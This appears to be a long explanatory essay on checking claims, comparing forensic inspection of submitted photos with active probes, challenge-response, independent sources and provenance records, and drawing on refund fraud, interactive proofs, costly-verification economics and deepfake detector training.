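# Checking Claims by Probing the World Instead of Inspecting What Was Submitted

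## Two ways to check a claim

Verification means deciding whether a claim is true. Someone who receives a claim with supporting material, such as a photograph, document or log file, can study that material for signs of forgery. They can also gather new evidence by asking for another photograph, setting a task that a forger would find hard, or consulting a source that the claimant does not control. Generative AI has made the choice between these methods more pressing, because convincing forgeries are now easy to make and AI systems have begun both to make claims and to check them.

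Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A buyer writes that a mug arrived broken and attaches a photo. The agent can inspect the photo. It can ask the buyer for a new one, taken from a specified angle, with the mug beside a code the agent has just chosen. Or it can ask the carrier for the parcel's delivery and weight records.

NDTV's *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds* describes a buyer who demanded a full refund for a ceramic mug and sent a photo showing spiderweb-like cracks. The merchant, who always ships mugs in secure packaging, asked for a video, and the buyer immediately withdrew the refund request. The merchant ran the photo through an AI detector only after the dispute had ended this way, and the detector gave a 92% probability that the photo was artificial. The withdrawal alone doesn't prove that the claim was false, because some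 honest buyers would also give up on a refund for a cheap mug to save themselves the trouble.

Computer security calls the two parties the claimant and the verifier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidelines on proving identity online, and its *Glossary* defines the claimant as the person whose identity is in question and the verifier as the entity that confirms it. More generally, a *claimant* is any person or system that makes a claim and supplies material to support it, and a *verifier* is the person or system that must decide whether the claim is true. The material, here the photo, is an *artifact*.

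### Inspecting the artifact

*Artifact forensics* means judging an artifact by its own content and metadata (the data stored with a file, such as the time and the camera model), without asking for anything new. Some signs of fakery are visible to a careful viewer, such as the odd lighting that a clothing shop in the NDTV report noticed on a supposedly frayed collar. Software detectors look for fainter traces, and *Deepfake Media Forensics* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main ones. Image generators tend to disturb the fine texture of skin and hair. They also leave irregular pixels and edges, and patterns that appear only when an analyst breaks the image down into its spatial frequencies. Most detectors are neural networks that learn such traces from large collections of labelled real and fake images.

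The claimant doesn't have to cooperate with any of this, or even know about it. The refund agent could screen every incoming photo without making honest buyers wait longer for an answer. But the method assumes that forging leaves traces, that the detector can recognise them, and that they survive until the file arrives. Amerini and colleagues report problems with all three assumptions. Detectors often fail on images from generators newer than their training data. Social networks compress and resize pictures, which weakens the traces. A forger can also weaken them deliberately by compressing the file or adding noise, which forensics researchers call a laundering attack.

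Even a perfect detector would only show whether a photo had been manipulated, but the shop needs to know whether the mug arrived broken. An unaltered photo may show somebody else's broken mug, or the right mug after the buyer dropped it. Conversely, an honest buyer might use an AI tool to brighten a dim photo of a mug that did arrive broken. Many fakes are also mostly true. Lu, in *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds*, describes buyers who photographed the fruit they had received and then used AI to add mould.

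### Three kinds of active probe

An *active probe* is any step by which the verifier causes someone to produce new evidence, or fetches it. (Forensics researchers use "active" in another sense. For Amerini and colleagues it covers watermarks and signatures that a device or generator builds into a file in advance.)

The simplest probe is a *fresh view*, a new observation made at the verifier's request. The shop might ask to see the mug from the handle side. This assumes that an honest buyer still has the mug and will take the trouble, and that a dishonest one cannot make a second picture that agrees with the first. If the first picture shows a crack running down from the rim, the forger has to put it in the right place in the second, correctly foreshortened. How hard that is depends on the image generators available, so the probe can become weaker as they improve. Honest buyers may also be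 less willing than this assumes. Merchants told Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, that they ask for videos from several angles and that customers often refuse.

In a *challenge-response* check the verifier sets an unpredictable task and judges the reply, often against a time limit. The idea is clearest in cryptography. Suppose claimant and verifier share a secret key *k*. The verifier sends a new value *c*, and the claimant returns

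*r* = *H*(*k*, *c*),

where *H* is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform and infeasible to reverse. The verifier computes the same quantity and compares. An eavesdropper who recorded yesterday's exchange holds the right answer to yesterday's *c* and cannot use it today. Sending an old message again in this way is a replay attack, and the usual defence is a nonce, a value that the verifier never repeats with the same key. NIST points out that a nonce need not be unpredictable, and treats unpredictability as a separate requirement.

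In the mug example, the code must be unpredictable. If the agent makes up a code and asks the buyer to write it on a card next to the mug, no photo from last week can contain it, but a buyer who could guess the code could prepare the photo in advance. The request therefore combines two probes, since the angle tests the object and the code tests when the photo was taken. It relies on the buyer having the real mug at hand instead of a secret key, so there is no mathematical barrier to adding a handwritten code to an old picture with an image editor. A time limit helps only while the forger's tools are too slow to meet it. A *liveness test* applies the same idea to people. It checks that a living person is in front of the camera or microphone now, for example by asking for a movement and watching the reaction.

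Fresh views and challenges share a weakness. The reply comes through the claimant's own device, and the verifier has to assume that a camera pointed at the world produced it. Someone can bypass the camera and feed a prepared file straight into the program, which NIST calls an injection attack.

An *independent channel* is a source of evidence outside the claimant's device. The claimant cannot influence it, and its errors do not share a cause with the artifact's. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) recommends a common form, out-of-band verification. An employee who receives a wire transfer request by email or video call confirms it by another route, such as calling a number already on file. An impostor would then have to compromise two channels at once.

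Checking a claim against an outside source doesn't require the claimant to be honest or willing to help, but it does require the source to be reliable. The verifier must reach that source independently, for example by calling the number on file instead of the one in the email, or by looking up a parcel in the carrier's database instead of relying on the buyer's screenshot. The source's information must also have a separate origin from the claim. If the carrier marked the parcel "damaged" because the buyer phoned to complain, the record can't corroborate the buyer's claim.

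The source must also be relevant to the question. The carrier's weight record can show that a parcel left the shop empty, and its delivery record can show that the buyer sent a photo of damage before the parcel arrived. But a broken mug weighs as much as a whole one, and neither record can show whether the mug cracked on the way unless a driver noted it.

Whether evidence is independent also depends on who is judging it. China Daily (2025) describes a fruit seller in the city of Jiaxing who films every parcel before dispatch, recording the fruit's colour and size and a serial number. Buyers cannot alter those films, so for the seller they are independent evidence of what left the shop. For the sales platform, which has to judge between seller and buyer, they are another artifact submitted by an interested party. When the seller's daughter submitted them with the suspicious photos, the platform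 rejected the complaint for insufficient evidence.

### Signed records of origin

A signed record of where a file came from is a third kind of evidence, between forensics and probing. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that supports it records statements about when and where the file originated, which edits followed, and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash of the content, a short digest that changes if the file is altered, and signs the whole record with a private key. The recipient's software uses the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file or the record since, and checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

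A verifier checking a digital signature examines only what the claimant sent, as in forensics, but the check doesn't depend on the forger making a mistake. Amerini and colleagues call signatures "almost perfect" in this respect, because a genuine one always passes and forging one is computationally infeasible.

C2PA says explicitly that a valid record shows a file's origin and history but cannot by itself show that the content is true. For the mug, the record could establish that a certain phone took the photo on Tuesday and that no recorded edit followed, but not whose mug it was or who broke it. A missing record means little, since the standard is voluntary and anyone can strip the record from a file. When asked whether people should distrust media that lack credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe." It offers a partial remedy for stripped records, an invisible watermark or a stored fingerprint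 that leads back to a copy of the record kept elsewhere.

Labels on AI-made content have a similar gap. China has required them since September 2025, but the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu told China Daily that fraudsters can remove the labels or use foreign tools.

### Two kinds of error

Each of these checks can fail in two ways. A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts a false claim, and the shop pays for a mug that never broke. A *false rejection* occurs when the verifier rejects a true claim, and an honest buyer goes without a refund. These terms are less ambiguous than the more familiar "false positive" and "false negative", whose meaning depends on what one is looking for. Amerini and colleagues use "false positive" for two opposite mistakes, first for a genuine image that a detector flags as fake and, a few lines later, for a fake signature that passes as authentic.

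A detector usually returns a score, and the shop has to choose a threshold above which it treats a photo as fake. Suppose three fakes score 92, 70 and 40, and four genuine photos score 60, 30, 20 and 10. With a threshold of 65, the shop accepts one of the three fakes and turns away no honest buyers. If it lowers the threshold to 35, it catches every fake but turns away one of the four honest buyers. No threshold avoids both errors, because one genuine photo scores higher than one of the fakes.

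Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the *AUC* (area under the curve). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The seven photos form twelve pairs of one fake and one genuine picture, and the fake has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

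An AUC is not enough to work out how many accusations will be wrong, because that also depends on how common fakes are. If 100 of 10,000 refund photos are fake and a detector errs on 5% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine photos, it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine photos. About five in six of the buyers it flags are then honest. For the same reason, the detector's 92% for the cracked mug is not the probability that the buyer cheated, unless someone has calibrated the tool on claims like those the shop receives. Probes also wrongly reject some claims, for example when an honest buyer has already thrown the pieces away, and they take time.

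### Agents that can choose a check

The shop's refund agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, together with software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this software scaffolding. When the model needs something from outside, it writes a *tool call*, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as the carrier lookup and a parcel number. The scaffolding runs the lookup and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then makes another call or gives its verdict. A *tool-using agent* is a model that works towards a goal in this kind of loop, choosing the steps itself. The agent therefore chooses between forensics and a probe by choosing which tool to call, and an experimenter can log and count those calls.

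*Reinforcement learning* is a common way to shape such choices. The agent attempts many cases, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. In a simulated refund case, the designer knows whether the mug was broken, so the reward can depend on whether the verdict was right. This reward may still teach the wrong habit. If the agent earns one point for a correct verdict, loses a little for each probe, and trains on crude fakes, it scores best by judging from the photo alone. It may keep doing so after the fakes improve.

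Can training instead produce a stable preference for independent checks, which seek evidence outside the claimant's control, when that evidence is available and worth the effort? *VeriCUA* (Wang et al., 2026) provides some evidence that checking is a trainable skill. It describes a system that judges whether other agents have completed tasks on computers and phones. Wang et al. found that larger models and worked examples did little to improve verifiers that relied on prompting alone. They argue that a verifier can tell how useful a check is only by trying it, and they trained their system to learn what to check and when to stop. Learning which checks are worth doing is not quite the same as learning to prefer independent ones, since a quick look at the claimant's own material is sometimes worth doing too.

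The other question is how to tell whether the training worked. A case in which the buyer can edit the carrier's record is a more telling test than accuracy or a count of carrier queries. An agent that really prefers independent sources would look for another one, while an agent that had only learned to call the carrier would still call it. Accuracy can't settle the question, because an agent that inspects photos and one that queries the carrier may reach the same verdicts when the fakes are poor. A count of carrier queries can't settle it either, because the agent may make them only because its instructions list that tool first or the query is free.

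## Theory: what a fresh question or an independent source adds

A check is useful to the extent that true claims pass it more often than false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes this exact. Write the odds that a claim is false as the number of false claims per true one. Then

odds after the check = odds before × *L*,

where *L*, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that a false claim produces the observed result, divided by the probability that a true claim produces it. When *L* is 1 the verifier has learned nothing, however sophisticated the check. A claimant who prepares evidence in advance can often push *L* towards 1. An unpredictable question or an outside source makes that harder, though not always by much.

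### Evidence prepared in advance

Suppose that one refund claim in ten is false and, for simplicity, that every false claim comes with a fake photo and every true claim with a genuine one. The shop's detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine photos. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 90 fakes and 90 genuine photos, and passes 10 fakes and 810 genuine photos. Before the check, a photo has a 10% chance of being fake. That chance falls to 10/820, or about 1.2%, if the photo passes, and rises to 90/180, or 50%, if it is flagged.

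The 90% holds only for fakes like those used to measure it. A forger who has the same detector, or one that behaves similarly, can test fakes privately, so the shop never sees the ones that fail. If the detector flags each attempt with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it flags all of 22 attempts is 0.9²², or about 0.10. So a forger who makes 22 versions of the picture and submits one that passes cuts the detection rate from 90% to about 10%. In practice, the versions may share a trace that gets them all flagged, and the forger then has to switch generators or alter the file to remove the trace.

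Once the detector flags only 10% of fakes, it passes 90 of the 100 fakes and 810 of the 900 genuine photos. A photo that passes then has a 90/900, or 10%, chance of being fake, the same as before the shop ran the detector.

| Share of fakes flagged | Chance that a passing photo is fake | Chance that a flagged photo is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

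Moving the threshold may help, but not if the forger has matched the full distribution of scores that genuine photos receive. The AUC is then 0.5, and no threshold does better than chance. Keeping the detector secret slows the forger down, unless some public detector makes similar mistakes.

The shop has trouble partly because the forger finishes the photo before the shop does anything, and can test it in advance against any check the shop is known to run.

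### Unpredictable questions

A challenge reverses that order. Suppose the verifier picks one of *N* equally likely challenges, and the forger has prepared a reply to just one of them. With probability 1/*N* the verifier happens to pick that one. Otherwise the forger has to synthesise a reply before time runs out, and succeeds with probability *p*. The forger's overall chance of passing is

1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*p*.

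If a challenge is picked at random from 100 possibilities, a forger who has prepared one reply and cannot synthesise others has a 1% chance of passing. With *m* replies prepared for *N* possible challenges, the chance is at least *m*/*N*, so asking to see one of the four sides of a mug achieves little against someone who has a picture of each.

Honest buyers sometimes fail too. If 95% of them pass, 855 of the 900 honest claims in the example pass, and the chance that a passing claim is false depends on *p* as follows.

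| *p* | Forger passes (*N* = 100) | Chance that a passing claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 10.5% |

At *p* = 0.1, the challenge does about as well as the detector did against careless forgers. At about 0.95, forgers pass as often as honest buyers, so the challenge is worthless. Above that, passing is very weak evidence of forgery. Making the challenge more elaborate barely helps, since raising *N* from 100 to 10,000 at *p* = 0.5 only lowers the forger's chance of passing from 50.5% to 50.005%. Real-time face swaps, which replace a caller's face during a live video call, are one reason *p* has been rising.

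A time limit keeps *p* low only while forgers are slower than honest buyers. If buyers need about a minute to photograph a mug beside a code and a convincing edit takes an hour, a ten-minute limit separates buyers from forgers well. If the edit takes thirty seconds, any limit long enough for buyers is also long enough for forgers.

Repeating the challenge catches forgers who passed by a lucky guess, but not those who can answer any challenge. Let *p* be 0.3 and *N* be 100, so that a forger passes one round with probability 0.307. If the rounds were independent, three of them would cut this to about 0.03. But suppose that 30% of forgers have a tool that can answer any challenge and the rest must guess. The first group passes every round, so the forgers' overall pass rate stays at about 0.30 however many rounds the verifier adds.

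A failed challenge is also weaker evidence of a false claim than it may seem. With *p* = 0, 99 false claims and 45 honest ones fail, so about 69% of the failures are false claims. If 30% of honest buyers refuse or give up, 270 honest claims fail and the false share drops to 27%. Merchants already report frequent refusals, so it is risky to treat a refusal as proof that a claim is false.

### Interactive proofs

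For photographs, *p* depends on the tools forgers have. Theoretical computer science has challenges for which *p* is provably zero. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover, a claimant who has unlimited computing power and may be lying. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (Bharti, 2026) gives the two requirements. Completeness, which limits false rejection, means that if the statement is true, some prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Soundness, which limits false acceptance, means that if the statement is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability above 1/3. The verifier can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small by repeating the conversation and accepting if more than half the runs succeed.

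The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their points. A ring of six points and a graph made of two separate triangles both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but no renaming turns one into the other.

If two graphs are isomorphic, a claimant can prove it in writing by giving the renaming, which anyone can check line by line. There is no equally obvious document to show that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, because such a proof has to exclude every possible renaming, and even six points have 720. A conversation gets round this:

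1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the claimant the result.
3. The claimant answers which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin toss.

If the claim is true and the graphs are not isomorphic, the scrambled graph is isomorphic to exactly one of them, so a claimant with enough computing power always answers correctly. If the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic, a random renaming of either one is equally likely to produce any given scrambled graph. The scrambled graph then holds no information about the coin toss, so the claimant can only guess. No tool can improve on that guess, so repetition does work here. A false claimant survives one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability (1/2)*ᵏ*, which is below one in a thousand after ten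 rounds and below one in a million after twenty. This is the challenge formula with *N* = 2 and *p* = 0.

The verifier never has to compare the graphs itself. It could easily do so for six points, but large graphs can be much harder to compare. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz (2026) write in *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* that simple tests such as counting neighbours often identify many points, and that the hard cases are those in which large sets of points stay indistinguishable. Their algorithm has the best proved running time for general graphs, but the number of steps still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of points. No known algorithm for general graphs runs in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the input's size.

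The graph protocol works only if the coin toss stays secret, because a claimant who knew it could answer every round correctly whatever the graphs were. Interactive proofs in general don't need this secrecy. Bharti notes that wherever one exists, there is also a version in which the verifier sends random strings and hides nothing. It is enough that the claimant cannot see the next question before answering the last. If the questions followed a fixed rule, a claimant could work out the entire conversation beforehand and submit it as a document, and the verifier would gain nothing by asking questions instead of reading.

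Comparing three classes of problems shows how much interaction adds. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a written proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. IP contains those that have interactive proofs. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A theorem from the early 1990s establishes that IP = PSPACE. Bharti credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, to Shamir, and to Shen.

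Suppose someone claims that the first player can force a win in a game with a large board and a moderate limit on the number of moves. The obvious written proof lists a winning reply to every line of play, and the number of lines grows exponentially with the length of the game. Under the theorem, a verifier can check the claim in a conversation of manageable length. The number of messages seems to have to grow with the size of the game, because a verifier limited to a fixed number can check only claims in a class called AM. Bharti notes that AM equals PSPACE only if the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of NP, collapses to a finite number of levels, which most theorists doubt.

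Soundness also holds whatever technology the prover has, as long as the parties exchange only ordinary, non-quantum messages. Bharti proves that, in this case, even hypothetical physics stronger than quantum mechanics would not help the prover. A checker who asks for a second photo has no similar guarantee.

Interaction is stronger than written proof only if PSPACE is larger than NP, which theorists believe but have not proved. NP lies inside PSPACE because anything with a short written proof also has an interactive one. The better-known question of whether P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, equals NP was also open as of December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The theorist Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the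 blog Computational Complexity, explains that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, may be much weaker than general computation. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson puts his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% earlier in the year, then raised it a point after the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

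Practical challenges can ask for a digital signature or a reply computed with a secret key, which a verifier can check quickly. If P = NP, there would be a polynomial-time method of forging them, although Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) points out that it might be too slow ever to use. The security of these systems is therefore a well-supported conjecture, unlike the false claimant's one-half chance in the graph protocol, which has been proved.

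Interactive proofs deal with statements about data that both parties already hold. A verifier checking an event in the world, such as whether a mug cracked in a delivery van, has to estimate *p* from experience.

### Independent sources

A verifier can also question more than one party. In a multi-prover interactive proof, two or more provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin, like suspects interviewed in separate rooms. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) recalls that when he wrote his doctoral thesis in 1989, nobody knew whether extra provers added power. A year later he, László Babai and Carsten Lund proved that multi-prover proofs cover exactly NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that NEXP is larger than PSPACE. If so, a verifier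 can check more by questioning several separated provers than by questioning one. The provers must be kept apart because, if they could confer during the questioning, they would amount to a single prover.

Ordinary sources are rarely so well separated. Suppose each of two sources wrongly confirms a false claim with probability *q*, and the second copies the first with probability *c* and otherwise judges for itself. The first errs with probability *q*. Given that error, the second repeats it by copying with probability *c*, or makes the same mistake on its own with probability (1 − *c*)*q*. Both therefore wrongly confirm with probability

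*q*(*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*).

The table below shows the results for *q* = 0.1. The last column again assumes that one claim in ten is false, and also that both sources always confirm true claims.

| *c* | Both confirm a false claim | Chance that a claim is false after two confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.61% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |

With *c* = 1 the second source adds nothing, and the figure stays at the 1.1% that one confirmation gives. An independent second source cuts the error by a factor of ten, but one that copies half the time cuts it by less than half. If each further source has a 50% chance of copying the first, it takes four of them to match one that never copies, because 0.55⁴ is about 0.09. AI agents that count copies as corroboration are in effect assuming that *c* is zero.

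A verifier can estimate *c* from old cases in which the truth later came out. It takes the cases where the first source wrongly confirmed the claim and finds the share where the second source did too. If that share is 55%, and the second source errs 10% of the time on its own, then *c* = (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5. This estimate covers accidental copying, but it may be useless against a claimant who tries to corrupt both sources, because the old cases may not include such an attack.

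### When varied evidence fails to confirm more

Philosophers of science have long held that varied evidence supports a hypothesis better than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. They call this the variety-of-evidence thesis. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis can fail when the verifier is unsure whether its sources are reliable.

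A simple version of their model applies to a shop whose buyer says a parcel arrived empty. The shop wants to know whether the parcel was already underweight at the depot. It can take two readings from one scale, or one reading from each of two scales. Each scale is reliable with probability *ρ*, and a reliable scale is always right. An unreliable scale gives random readings, which are "underweight" with probability *a* regardless of the parcel's actual weight. Suppose both readings are "underweight".

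With a single scale, an underweight parcel produces this result with probability *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*a*², and a normal parcel with probability (1 − *ρ*)*a*². The readings therefore multiply the odds that the parcel was underweight by

1 + *ρ*/((1 − *ρ*)*a*²).

With two separate scales, each reading contributes its own factor, and together they multiply the odds by

(1 + *ρ*/((1 − *ρ*)*a*))².

For *ρ* = *a* = 0.2, the single scale gives a factor of 7.25 and the two scales only 5.06. Repeating the same measurement is better here because a broken scale would seldom read "underweight" twice in a row. The second reading is therefore evidence that the scale works, which also makes the first reading more credible. With two scales, a reading from one is evidence about the other's reliability only through what it implies about the parcel. The single scale gives the larger factor exactly when (1 − *ρ*)(1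 − *a*) is greater than 1/2.

This requires both *ρ* and *a* to be below one half. The verifier must start out thinking the source is probably broken, and a broken source must confirm less than half the time. A shop that consults a carrier's database because it expects the database to be right doesn't meet the first condition.

The model also assumes that an unreliable source answers at random each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random source with a systematically biased one, which gives the same answer whatever the truth. If the broken scale in the example is stuck on one reading, and that reading is "underweight" with probability 0.2, a second weighing on it adds nothing. The factor for two weighings on one scale falls to 2.25, while two scales still give 5.06. Claveau found that the thesis holds in this setting when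 one compares full independence with full dependence, but between those extremes more independence does not always mean more support.

The biased source is usually the better model for checking claims. A buyer who has faked one photo will fake the next in the same direction, so asking for more photos is like reweighing the parcel on a stuck scale. Bovens and Hartmann's exception applies more naturally to an instrument that nobody is trying to manipulate.

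### When a probe is worth its cost

Probes take time and annoy honest people. In decision theory, the value of information is how much the verifier's expected loss falls when it acts on the probe's result instead of only on what it already knows. The probe is worth making if that value outweighs these drawbacks.

Suppose a mug costs $20 and the shop values the harm of turning away an honest buyer at $60. If one claim in ten is false, the shop loses an average of 0.1 × $20 = $2 per claim by paying every claim and 0.9 × $60 = $54 by refusing every claim, so without further evidence it should pay. Even a perfect probe could therefore save the shop at most $2 per claim.

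If a probe catches 90% of false claims and wrongly fails 2% of honest ones, a shop that acts on its result loses 0.1 × 0.1 × $20 = $0.20 on false claims that slip through and 0.9 × 0.02 × $60 = $1.08 on honest buyers it refuses. The total is $1.28, so the probe is worth $0.72. Even accurate information has no value if it cannot change the decision. If the probe wrongly failed 5% of honest buyers, for example, a claim that failed would have only a two-thirds chance of being false. With these stakes the shop should still pay, so the probe would be worth nothing.

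If a probe costs $1, the shop should not probe every claim, but it can run the detector first. This assumes that running the detector costs almost nothing and that its mistakes are independent of the probe's. When the detector catches 90% of fakes, a flagged claim is false with probability one half, and probing it is worth $8.40. A claim that passes is so likely to be honest that probing it is worth nothing. The shop would then probe 180 claims in 1,000, spending $180 to save $1,512. Here even a weak forensic check is useful for choosing which claims to probe. Once forgers have tuned their fakes, however, a flagged claim is no more suspicious than any other, the probe is again worth $0.72, and by this calculation the shop should stop checking altogether.

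That conclusion treats the number of false claims as fixed, when in fact people cheat less if they expect someone to check. Suppose a cheat gains $20 from a paid claim and loses $60 if caught, perhaps because the shop closes the account. If the shop probes a random fraction *f* of claims and the probe catches 90% of false ones, the expected gain from cheating is

$20 × (1 − 0.9*f*) − $60 × 0.9*f* = $20 − $72*f*.

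The expected gain falls to zero at *f* = 0.28, so probing 28% of claims removes the incentive to cheat. If the shop refuses the false claims it catches but imposes no further penalty, no amount of checking makes the expected gain negative, because a caught cheat loses only the effort of making the photo.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) examines which claims to check when checking costs money. In its model, two people have an agreement, and one of them privately observes their own income. The other can learn it only by paying for an audit. If the report alone decides whether an audit takes place, every unaudited report must lead to the same payment. Otherwise the informed person would always choose the unaudited report with the lowest payment. The auditor therefore concentrates on low reports, which people would use to justify paying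 less. For refunds, the same reasoning suggests that a shop can safely give a small flat credit without checking, but should check people who ask for more. If it paid any stated loss up to $50 unchecked, it should expect many customers to claim $50 whatever they had lost. Townsend also showed that auditing at random can do better than a fixed rule about which reports to audit.

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) study how a principal should give one item to one of several people who all want it. Each person privately knows how much the principal would gain by choosing them. The principal can check any report at a cost but cannot charge for the item. The best rule names one person as the favourite and sets a threshold for net value, which is a person's reported value minus the cost of checking it. If nobody else's net value exceeds the threshold,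 the favourite gets the item and the principal checks no one. Otherwise the principal checks only the person with the highest net value, who gets the item if the report is true.

Suppose a shop has one replacement left of a discontinued mug, and two buyers want it. Each buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. The best threshold then corresponds to a report of 40, where the shop gains nothing on average by considering the favourite's rival. Giving the mug to the favourite unchecked yields 50 on average, and picking the better of the favourite and a rival worth 40 yields 58, less 8 for the check. So the shop makes no check when the rival reports below 40, which happens 40% of the time, and one check otherwise. The buyers have no reason to exaggerate, because an exaggeration that would win the mug also triggers the check that exposes it.

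Both models assume that the verifier can commit to a policy. In the refund example, suppose that probing 28% of claims deters every cheat. The remaining failures all come from honest buyers, so on any given day the shop would do better to skip the probes and pay. But if buyers work that out, cheating becomes profitable again. The verifier therefore has to keep probing through long stretches when it catches no cheats, and it is easy to mistake those stretches for evidence that the checks are wasteful.

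### The regress objection

One objection to probing is that it only moves the verifier's trust somewhere else. The result of every probe reaches the verifier through some channel, such as the buyer's camera, a telephone line or the program that queries the carrier's database. The verifier must either trust that channel or check it through another, which also needs to be trusted. Ancient sceptics raised a similar problem about knowledge in general, that any test of truth seems to need a further test to show that it is a good one.

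In a well-known example from computing, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a tampered compiler. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run. The tampered one inserts a back door whenever it translates the login program, and it adds the same tampering to any new copy of itself. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source code, and someone who reads all of it will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from clean source doesn't help, because the tampered compiler does the rebuilding.

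*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a way to detect a hidden attack in a compiler. The verifier uses a second compiler with a separate history to build the suspect compiler's source code. The resulting compiler then builds the same source code again, and the verifier compares the output bit by bit with the suspect compiler. Under suitable conditions the two should match exactly, and a difference points to tampering. The second compiler only has to be free of the same hidden attack, so an attacker who wants to escape detection must corrupt both compilers.

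The general reply to the regress is similar. Some channels are harder to corrupt than others, so a verifier can make progress by moving to a harder one, even if it never reaches one that is beyond doubt. Suppose it costs $1 to fake a photo and $500 to get someone to alter a carrier's record. Nobody would pay $500 to steal a $20 mug, so the record is good enough for that claim, but it would not be good enough for a fraudulent transfer of $200,000. The number of claims matters too, because a bribed employee who alters a hundred records for the same $500 brings the price down to $5 each.

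Repeated checks through one channel share that channel's weaknesses. A corrupted sensor can spoil every fresh view taken through it. Likewise, if there is a 1% chance that a dishonest claimant controls the carrier's database, querying it repeatedly cannot reduce the chance of accepting the false claim below 1%. Calling the driver might, if whoever altered the database cannot also influence the driver.

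## Laboratory tests of forensic detectors

The shop's detector in the worked example caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of genuine photos. In laboratory tests, the best video detector of 2026 does roughly that well on fakes from generators that weren't used in its training. Most others do far worse, and a few rate certain fakes as less suspicious than genuine footage. Much of the difference comes from which fakes the detectors were trained on.

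### From traces to a verdict

When a program pastes a generated face into a real video frame, the pasted region differs slightly from its surroundings in sharpness, colour and noise, and its boundary forms a blending seam. Programs that generate the whole frame leave no seam, but most of them work on a compressed numerical description of the picture, which a network called a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) point out in *TwinD* that the decoder leaves traces in every image it produces, whatever the earlier steps were.

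Analysts also use cues unrelated to AI. The pixels of a camera sensor vary a little in sensitivity, which gives all the camera's photos a common noise pattern. A region without that pattern probably came from elsewhere. JPEG compression rounds off detail in blocks of eight by eight pixels, and the blocks in a pasted region may not line up with those in the rest of the image. In video, a living face changes colour very faintly with each heartbeat. Metadata may name an editing program or give a date that contradicts the claim, although anyone can change or delete it.

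TwinD, which looks for faked faces in video, shows how a detector learns its cues from labelled examples.

1. Yermakov and colleagues collected 7,652 frames of real faces and 22,907 fakes from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of altered videos.
2. They made further fakes out of the real frames. For one kind, they passed a frame through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and decodes it again, and then put the original pixels back in a random region. In symbols, *fake* = *M* × *original* + (1 − *M*) × *decoded copy*, where *M* is 1 for the restored pixels and 0 elsewhere. For the other kind, they altered a frame's colours and sharpness and blended it with the original inside a soft round patch, which creates a seam.
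3. They paired each fake with the real frame behind it and applied the same random blur, compression and other changes to both. The network then could not tell them apart by the person, the lighting or the quality of the file.
4. The network gave each frame a probability of being fake, and the training algorithm adjusted its weights to bring these probabilities closer to the labels.
5. To score a new video, the program crops the face from up to 32 frames and averages the results.

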